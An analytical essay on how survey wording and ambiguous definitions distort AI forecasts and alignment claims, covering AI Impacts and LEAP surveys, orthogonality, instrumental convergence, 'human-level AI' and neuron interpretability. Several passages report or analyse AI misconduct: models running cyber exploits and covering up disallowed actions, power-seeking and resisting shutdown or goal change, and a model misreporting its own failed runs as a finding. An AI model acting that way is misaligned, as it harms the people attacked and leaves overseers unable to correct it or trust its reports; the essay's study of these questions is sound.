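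Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to survey wording. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites a 2023 survey about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they first saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning and then gave odds of the form "1 in X". The first answer is 750,000 times the second. The answer format doesn't change what extinction means, so the likely causes are the examples and the difficulty of expressing tiny chances as percentages.

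We can tell the two kinds of effect apart by asking what would happen if the researchers explained exactly what they meant. The person with the floor lamp would change their answer. The person who said 5% already knew what extinction was, so they would have no reason to change theirs. Explaining a question can therefore correct for different readings of it, but not for anchoring. Both problems seem to affect surveys about the future of AI, where researchers have found it hard to tell the two apart.

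### All tasks or all occupations

The largest of these surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, the group received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in October 2025. They asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything.

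One group of 1,714 people forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both concerned feasibility, not adoption by society.

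Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averages reached 50% at these dates:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The order of the dates is as surprising as the size of the gap. If an occupation is a complicated task, or is made up of tasks, then machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so occupations couldn't come later. The wide reading of "Model M is aligned" entails the narrow one in the same way. But different people answered the two questions, so the order doesn't show that any single researcher held inconsistent opinions.

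Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". Some possible explanations involve how people read the questions. People may take "task" to mean a short, well-defined piece of work, such as translating a page or folding laundry. An occupation also involves deciding what needs doing and taking responsibility for it, so machines could do every "task" in this sense long before they could replace a manager. Automating every task would then not entail automating every occupation, and both dates could be right.

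In a preprint with the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more explanations. People may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. They may also have taken "full automation of labor" to require that employers actually use the machines, although the definition ruled this out.

Another difference is that only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This makes their forecasts conditional, so someone who expected a war or a disaster to set research back by decades could give a later date for occupations without misreading either question. But probably too few researchers expected such a setback for this to explain the 69-year gap.

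The preceding questions may have mattered more. Before forecasting full automation, people forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that would happen. Anyone who has just given a date for the hardest case will find it difficult to give an earlier one for all occupations together. Answering these questions first could have made people more careful or anchored them to a late date. Either way, it would have changed their answers without changing what "occupation" meant to them.

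The two sets of questions differed in all these respects at once, so we can't tell from the survey how much each difference contributed to the 69-year gap. We can't attribute the whole gap to either the ambiguity of "task" or a quirk of psychology.

### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

Another comparison in the survey does isolate a wording effect. Half of the respondents received fixed years and gave probabilities, such as the chance that machines will outperform people at every task within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years.

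For someone with settled opinions, the two questions are two ways of reporting the same curve. If she thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years, she should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years, and "20 years" when asked how long until the chance is 50%. But on average, people given fixed years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while people given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

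Both versions defined the event identically, so different readings of "task" can't explain why one figure is twice the other. People offered 50 years as an option may take it as a reasonable scale for the answer, while those who choose their own years may start from something nearer. Many researchers may also have had no settled forecast and made up their answers on the spot.

This effect can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations either. Both groups included people who received each version, and the dates of 2047 and 2116 combine answers to both versions.

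Grace and colleagues also tried a third, indirect method. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated that rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years in the direct forecast for all tasks and far from the 93 years for all occupations. But reaching human level in one area is easier than outperforming people in all of them, so the agreement with the "tasks" figure may be partly accidental.

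### Four ways to ask about extinction

The same survey contained four questions about the worst outcomes of AI. In the general question, everyone had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then received one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

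| What the question asked about | Gave the bad outcome at least about 10% |
|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" effects, as one of five outcomes | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 51% |

Some of these differences make sense. Extinction within 100 years is less likely than extinction at any time, and fewer people gave it 10%. Both claims are clear, and careful respondents should have given them different probabilities.

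The last row is harder to justify. If people go extinct because they can't control AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction, so the fourth claim entails the second and can't be more probable than it. The difference is only four percentage points, and the groups contained 661 and 1,321 people, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, it is probably because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

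The general question produced the fewest high answers, although it should have produced the most if people had answered consistently. It assumes that the machines will exist, which removes one reason for a low number, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may give each a moderate amount and leave little for the last.

The median answer to every version was 5% or 10%. This is remarkably stable by the standards of the extinction survey that Bouchard cites, but all four questions asked for percentages, so the results don't show how the same researchers would have answered in the form "1 in X".

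### The LEAP scenario question

People confused one question with another in a more recent survey, and the confusion is unusually well documented. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with 339 experts. One question described three levels that AI capabilities might reach by the end of 2030.

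| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a skilled person 8 hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Good enough for a publisher after ordinary editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Research | AI reviews the literature but rarely solves hard problems | AI and human assistants make rapid but incremental advances | AI does years of work in days, weeks or months |
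| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The survey question was what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, will choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress, rather than how likely each scenario is. The institute plans to put the scenarios to the panel in December 2030 and score the forecasts against the result. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

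Murphy and colleagues first presented these figures as probabilities. According to their summary, the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum left out "most closely mirroring" and gave a 23% chance of a rapid scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer.

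Murphy and colleagues also reported that 23% of experts expected AI to score at least 90% on a difficult mathematics test by 2030. That figure is the share of experts who made a certain forecast, while the other 23% is a forecast of how many experts will give a certain answer. A reader could easily mistake either for the probability of an event, much as people in Berlin mistook a probability of rain for a number of hours.

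### What "best matching" includes

Bouchard, who writes on the same forum, made three objections. One was that the published summary should have kept the words "best matching". The panelists had to choose one of the three scenarios and could not answer "none of these". If AI made no progress at all before 2031, "slow" would still be the closest match, although most of its description would be false. "Rapid" could also be the closest match even if no AI had written a prize-worthy novel. The chance that a scenario is the best match is therefore at least as high as the chance that it comes true as described, and may be much higher.

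Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, agreed and promised to add the qualification.

The phrase also leaves each respondent to decide how to weigh different capabilities. Suppose that in 2030 no human freelancer can outperform AI at software, while household robots still struggle with dishwashers. The first fact matches the rapid scenario and the second matches the slow one, so the best match depends on how much software counts relative to housework. Panelists were told only to choose the scenario that fits "in sum", so two who agree on every fact about AI in 2030 could vote differently.

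Respondents may not even agree on what it means to have a capability. The instructions required AI to do each thing about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost. Even so, Murphy reported that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, while Bouchard considered that scenario close to human-level general intelligence. She suggests that some people count a terrible novel as a novel, and that some are satisfied if an AI system succeeds half the time. Some also take the listed abilities as the only ones AI has in the scenario, while others take them as examples from among thousands. These differences remained even though the scenario was described over several pages.

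### A chance, a majority and a share

Bouchard's second objection was that the institute had asked for a share of votes and reported it as a probability. She compared this to election forecasting, where a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of victory.

titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the forum, developed this into a full analysis and distinguished three questions:

- **Chance:** How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
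- **Majority:** How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- **Share:** What percentage of the panel will answer "rapid"?

The institute asked the third question, described it in a footnote as something like the second, and reported the answers as if it had asked the first.

The three can have different answers even for a perfect reasoner. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a probability of 23%. She thinks the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Her answer to the second question should be

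0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36.

For the third question, suppose the panel has 57 members. She expects 49 of them to answer "rapid" if it is rapid and 13 if it isn't. Her average is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 members, which is 37% of the panel. (titotal gives 20 members and 35%, slightly too low for these assumptions.) But she doesn't think 21 is likely, because she expects either 49 or 13.

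Whether she should answer 21 depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, her best answer is the average, 21, for the same reason that the Brier score rewards an honest probability. If the penalty is the size of the error, she should answer 13, the more likely of the two. titotal reports that the institute uses squared errors, but doubts that many people worked through this during a long survey.

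People may approach a question about future expert opinion very differently. Bouchard imagines a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, has erupted again. An eruption is hard to miss, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. Bouchard thought that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%, and someone who gives it 49% should answer 0%. If answers are scored by squared error, they should answer 51% and 49% instead.

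This suggests that the institute's first description would have been correct if everyone on the panel would recognise rapid progress when it happened and nobody would see it otherwise. The expected share of votes would then equal the probability of rapid progress. The volcano example meets this condition, but the AI scenarios don't, because panelists can agree about the facts and still disagree about which description fits best. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still answer 23% for "rapid", only because she expects 23% of her colleagues to apply the words more generously.

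### The institute's replies

Murphy initially defended presenting the results as probabilities, provided the words "best matching" were added. He explained that the question used a known method in which people forecast their peers' answers, so that researchers can reward good forecasts even when no official fact will settle the matter.

Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, also argued to titotal that even if Bob is so stubborn that he will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is useful to ask him what he expects the other experts to say. This separates Bob's own view from the panel's and lets researchers reward him for accuracy. They can check his forecast against a future vote, just as they could if a panel were to rule on whether people have free will.

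titotal accepted that some questions should be scorable, but replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone may say 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it. Someone else may say 50% because he thinks the panelists will answer at random. The institute had also asked other questions that nobody will score. One, about whether AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity or the wheel, told panelists in advance that it was too subjective to resolve. The need for a score therefore doesn't explain why the institute couldn't also have asked for the experts' own opinions on the three scenarios.

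By 2 December 2025 the institute had revised both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the problem did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the other results, but considered this result important because few of the 18 questions concerned AI progress as a whole.

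The revision describes the question correctly, but it can't show which question people answered. One of the forecasters, David Mathers, admitted that he had read it as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. The report had also confused the three versions, and it had dropped another question, about AI tutoring in schools, because of "substantial misinterpretation". If some people answered with a chance and others with a share, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions, so calling it either a chance or a share would be partly wrong.

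### Whether the slow scenario was an anchor

Bouchard's remaining objection was that the "slow" scenario described so much progress that it would raise people's expectations even if they understood the question. Someone who learns that AI doing half of all eight-hour software jobs and a working dishwasher robot count as slow progress may conclude that experts consider this the minimum to expect. She would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI hardly improves.

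Benjamin Tereick, a grantmaker who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that the answers showed little sign of this. He argued that experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them evidently didn't find it wildly ambitious as a minimum. Bouchard answered that someone could defend any result this way. If experts had given the slow scenario 95%, someone could have argued that they had seen through the framing. To measure an anchor's effect, researchers have to ask a second group a different version of the question and compare the answers.

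She is right. We would expect a result of 49% for the middle option from people who believe in moderate progress, but also from people who are unsure and pick the middle of whatever scale they see. Murphy replied that his team had tested versions that described current capabilities, and that longer questions tire people and make their answers worse. He also said that LEAP would include more tests of wording.

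Bouchard supported her case with other forecasts of the time. On Metaculus, for example, the median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, after the slow scenario's deadline. Since then, AI has generally progressed faster than people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. If the slow scenario did raise people's expectations, it may therefore have brought their answers closer to the truth, but that wouldn't make it a better way to find out what they believed.

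### Newer forecasts and what they forecast

The AI Impacts dates record what researchers thought in October 2023, and their forecast date for all tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another survey in 2024, whose results were still forthcoming in October 2025. Several newer forecasts from other groups give much earlier dates, but for different events.

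| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Futures Project's survey | AI is better than people at every *cognitive* task | Median of 2030 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that artificial general intelligence exists | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
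| AI Futures Project's authors, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The first and third rows both use the term "HLMI" but define it differently. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it means human-level machine intelligence and excludes physical work, while in the AI Impacts survey it means high-level machine intelligence and covers every task. Someone who searched for "HLMI forecasts" could find a 17-year difference and attribute all of it to changing opinions.

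The last row comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They define the event as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This could happen well before machines can do every job, so their forecast doesn't contradict a later date for full automation. But they also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is far more than the other forecasts in the table allow.

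The LEAP figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May. This time the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This is titotal's "majority" question, so the answers are probabilities of an event. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when it would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

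The date is easy to misread as the year by which experts think there is a 50% chance of general intelligence. For an expert who gives all the median answers, the overall chance that the panel will agree by 2050 is only 40% (0.8 × 0.5). For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between her answers for 2050 and 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

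Her forecast also depends on which definition she had in mind. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary requires an AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile worker on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the worker's cost. A footnote instead requires the system to outperform the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and mentions no cost limit. A system that beat nine out of ten lawyers but lost to the best one would meet the first standard for legal work and fail the second.

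## Four claims from AI alignment and their readings

Arguments about AI alignment often rely on short claims that sound more definite than they are. Any of the four claims below could easily come up for a vote in a survey or meeting. Each has several readings, and evidence for one reading often has little to do with another.

### Any intelligence with any goal

People often shorten the orthogonality thesis to "intelligence and goals are independent". They use it against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated it as a claim about possible minds. With some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The thesis now has at least three readings:

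- **Possible:** for almost any level of intelligence and almost any final goal, an agent with both could exist.
- **Buildable:** if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with almost any final goal.
- **Trained:** the methods that developers use leave the two unrelated, so knowing how capable a model is tells us nothing about its goals.

The first reading is Bostrom's. Armstrong defends it in *General Purpose Intelligence* and then argues for the second. One of Armstrong's examples is AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that would need unlimited computing power. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, and the mathematics is the same whatever the reward is for. Armstrong also argues that agents with nearly arbitrary goals could physically exist.

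The third reading is about engineering, as is Lifland and colleagues' warning that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. Their warning requires only that making an AI more capable won't by itself give it the right goals, not that capability and goals are completely unrelated.

The second reading entails the first for every goal it covers, but neither entails the third. For example, a car of any colour could have any engine, but a manufacturer might still paint only its fastest cars red. The third reading doesn't entail the first either. If every trained model ended up with the same goal, we could learn nothing about a model's goal from its capability, even if most other combinations of capability and goal were impossible.

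On the first reading, the main evidence is philosophical argument. Some critics hold that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved to act on it. Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligence". If it means skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, it is hard to see why it would exclude any particular goal. If it includes judging which goals are worth having, a very intelligent agent with a pointless goal seems contradictory. The caveats also matter, since an agent whose goal was to be as stupid as possible would not stay intelligent for long.

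The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) notes that Bostrom answers some critics by supposing that a superintelligent AI *could be* programmed with final goals that never change and that override everything else. This is enough to defend the first reading, which requires only that such an agent be possible, but it is not evidence of how often training would produce one.

The third reading has to be checked against trained models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as both the most intelligent in the world and the best aligned with human values. If that is right, capability and good behaviour have improved together, at least at OpenAI. But the company worked on both, so the trend doesn't show that greater capability improves a model's goals by itself. "Unrelated" is therefore ambiguous as well. It could mean that the two don't go together in the models companies produce,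 or that neither causes the other. OpenAI's description would count against the first meaning but not the second.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents refute the idea that any sufficiently capable model will behave well. Capability and goals could still be related, because models could misbehave occasionally and still behave better on average as they become more capable.

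The possibility reading therefore deserves a much higher credence than the claim that capability and goals are unrelated in practice. Developers try to improve both, so it would be surprising if the two had no connection. Someone could consistently give 0.95 to the possibility reading and 0.05 to the claim about practice. If another person heard only the 0.95 and took it as a forecast about the next generation of models, any argument between them would be verbal. Two people who both mean the possibility reading may still disagree conceptually about what intelligence involves, and no experiment on a trained model is likely to settle that. A disagreement about what training does to goals is factual.

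### Most goals lead to power

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Money, computing power and staying switched on would help with most projects, from curing a disease to making paperclips. In Bostrom's version, sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals *will* pursue similar intermediate goals, because they have instrumental reasons to do so.

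This wording combines a claim about reasons with a prediction. An earlier post, Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), sets out the two theses side by side, and it is easy to miss that orthogonality is about which combinations are *possible* while convergence is about what agents *will* do.

| Reading | What it claims | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Most goals give an agent reason to seek power | Argument about goals, means and reasons |
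| Optimality | Most reward functions make seeking power optimal in a formal model | A mathematical proof |
| Behaviour | Trained systems will seek power | Observation of trained systems |

The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021). Its model has states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward over time. The power of a state is roughly the reward an optimal agent could expect to earn from there, averaged over many reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

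A tiny example shows why. Suppose an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. If the rewards of the four final states are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. Staying on is then optimal with probability 3/4. With n other states to choose from, the probability is

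n/(n + 1),

which approaches 1 as n grows.

The proof settles the optimality reading for environments that meet its conditions. But "most" depends on how we count reward functions. Counting treats them as if they were drawn at random, whereas developers choose them on purpose. A developer who gives the highest reward to switching off has chosen from the quarter of reward functions that make switching off optimal. The count also depends on how we divide up outcomes. If the model contained three different switched-off states, staying on would be optimal with a probability of only 3/6. And training doesn't always find an optimal policy, or give a model the goal of earning reward.

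In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studies the reasons reading using decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. Gallow finds that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its present desires, and those that give it more choices later.

The first bias, towards certainty, is less obvious than the other two. Suppose an agent can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between outcomes C and D, and it values each of the four at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is usually closer to the middle than a single random number is. The coin toss is therefore less likely to be the best of the three options, but the agent still picks it 7/24 of the time, or about 29%, compared with about 35% each for A and B.

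Gallow finds no similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including self-improvement and acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that the results give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. The third bias resembles Turner and colleagues' theorem. But an agent that likes to keep its options open need not want to take over a power station, so someone could accept both results and still reject the claim about "power" in its everyday sense.

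A later paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025), disputes another of the biases. It argues that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. A runner who decides on Friday to give up on Sunday's marathon does nothing irrational by staying in bed on Sunday. Gallow's agent, however, makes its choice while it still has the old desires. If it is offered a pill that would make it stop caring about paperclips, it can foresee that taking the pill would mean fewer paperclips. Whether rationality requires it to refuse the pill depends on which requirements apply when it chooses, and more data about AI systems won't settle that.

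Two other parts of the reasons reading need definitions. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Buying a second computer may raise an agent's chance of success compared with doing nothing, but lower it compared with spending the money on the project. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor a rival one, based on how well an act fits a goal, supports a dangerous form of convergence.

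Philosophers also disagree about when someone has a "reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what people have reason to do from what it would be coherent for them to do. A madman has reason to take the means to his mad ends if reasons are based on desires, but presumably not if they are based on value. Even then, he might be incoherent if he wanted the end and refused to take the means. If reasons are based on value, an AI with a worthless goal would have no reason to seek power for it, but its operators would still be concerned if it sought power anyway.

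The behaviour reading doesn't follow from either of the others, because an agent can fail to do what it has reason to do, and a trained system may be far from optimal. It doesn't depend on them either. A model might seek power because it imitates ambitious people in its training text, even if most goals gave it no reason to. The incidents that Lindsey lists are relevant because breaking into a computer system is one way of gaining power over it. But they don't show whether models would do this whatever their goals were. To test that, researchers could train otherwise similar models to pursue many different goals and see how often each one gathered resources that its task didn't need.

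A well-informed person could therefore be almost certain of the optimality reading, doubtful about the reasons reading, and confident that some trained systems will seek power. Logically, these credences can fall in any order, unlike credences in the narrow and wide readings of "Model M is aligned". A dispute over the optimality reading should end when both sides understand the proof. A dispute over the reasons reading is largely conceptual. What trained systems will do is a factual question and the most important of the three in practice, and the first two readings are only indirect evidence about it.

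### Human-level AI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had said artificial general intelligence (AGI) is here. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". A jagged system does much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. To decide whether such a system has reached "human level", we need to know which tasks count and which humans it has to match.

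In one common sense, AI reaches human level when it matches people on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Kamradt considers this effectively human-level performance on the benchmark.

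Even this reading needs to specify the software used to run the model. According to EconoTimes (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation measured 62.7% when it ran Astra with its standard software, but 99.9% with software adapted to the company's system. Two people could cite different scores without disagreeing about what the model did.

On a stricter reading, the claim is true only if AI does a job to the standard that an employer expects. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee.

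Hong and colleagues warn against reading that as 65% of the way to human level. The missing requirements may be the hardest ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This error would have made the conclusion wrong even if most of the report had been excellent.

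Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

One reason is that an index combines results from different fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of two slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Benchmarks also favour problems that are easy to grade, while Epoch's tasks include judging which of several findings matters most.

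Epoch's results also depend on which tasks it counts. It removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch dropped every task once AI had mastered it, "no model meets our standard on any task" would stay true as long as any tasks were left. The finding is good evidence that AI can't yet replace Epoch's staff, but it doesn't estimate how much of their work AI can do.

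The remaining readings compare AI with the strongest human experts. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project define a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI as one that beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

| Reading | Whom AI has to match | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 | Reached, with adapted software |
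| Office work | An Epoch employee | Not reached on any task in the November test |
| AI research | The best human AI researchers | Forecast as likely in 2027 |
| Virtually all tasks | The top experts in each field | Forecast at 35–65% before 2028 |

Both forecasts in the table are from Lifland and colleagues, and the first assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If an AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and AI research is one of those tasks, it should also qualify as a Superhuman AI Researcher. Anyone who gives 65% to the last row must then give at least 65% to the row above it for the same date. No such rule links AI research to office work, since an AI could design excellent experiments and still draw cluttered charts.

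The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution sped up progress by 1.7 times. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Most of their simple extrapolations from such data give a date of 2027 or 2028 for the AI researcher. Forecasting what happens after that requires a further model of how automated research speeds up progress, so the last row of the table rests on more assumptions.

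Their definitions are also easy to misread. The test for "replacing" the best researchers compares AI alone with people alone, so a company might still get better results from both together, even though "replacing" suggests that people would have nothing left to add. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use a similar comparison for a third milestone. They define an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, though the company might prefer to keep both.

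Lifland and colleagues also describe the most advanced milestone in two ways, as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. An adequate, cheap AI could automate a job without matching its best practitioners, and an AI that beat them at nearly everything could still fail at one task essential to the job. In the survey of AI researchers, the dates given for all tasks and for all occupations were decades apart, so it would be worth asking forecasters about the two descriptions separately.

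Much of the argument over whether AI *has reached* human level is therefore about what "human level" means. Someone who says yes because of ARC-AGI-3 and someone who says no because of Epoch's results may agree about what every model can do. They may still argue over the word "AGI", because it can attract investors or alarm regulators. The argument over whether AI *soon will* replace the best researchers is mostly factual. Its definition is clear enough for evidence to change people's forecasts, once they replace "soon" with a date.

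### Understanding individual neurons

A neural network contains many small units called neurons. For each piece of text, a neuron produces a number, called its activation, which affects what the network does next. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons are understandable. Many researchers have thought they are hard to understand because each one responds to several unrelated things.

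Cammarata's main estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Each neuron has two "poles", its positive activations and its negative activations. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 study that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Better tools and newer models explain much of the increase, but the two studies also counted different things.

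Suppose exactly 90% of poles have one job and every neuron has two poles. The share of *neurons* that pass then depends on the rule.

| A neuron counts as understandable if | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| At least one of its poles has one job | 90–100% |
| Each of its poles has one job | 80–90% |
| Both poles have the same one job | 0–90% |

The ranges arise because we don't know how the other 10% of poles are distributed. They affect 10% of neurons if they come in pairs, and 20% if each belongs to a different neuron. The value in the last row could be very low if a typical neuron does one thing when positive and another when negative. Counting poles separately is reasonable, since a person could understand both jobs, but "90% of neurons have one job" would be a different claim.

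The result also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron that Cammarata discusses responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one narrow job if we count only strong activations, but either a broad job or several related ones if we include weak activations. Cammarata says that the 90% shifts with such choices and is a rough guide.

Other researchers have used different readings of "understandable". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two functions if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output, because in both cases it makes the model more likely to write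 "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure is a share of cases and Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles, so we can't subtract the first from 100% and compare the result with the second. A neuron that occasionally contributed two concepts at once might count as a failure in a list of neurons but add very little to a count of cases.

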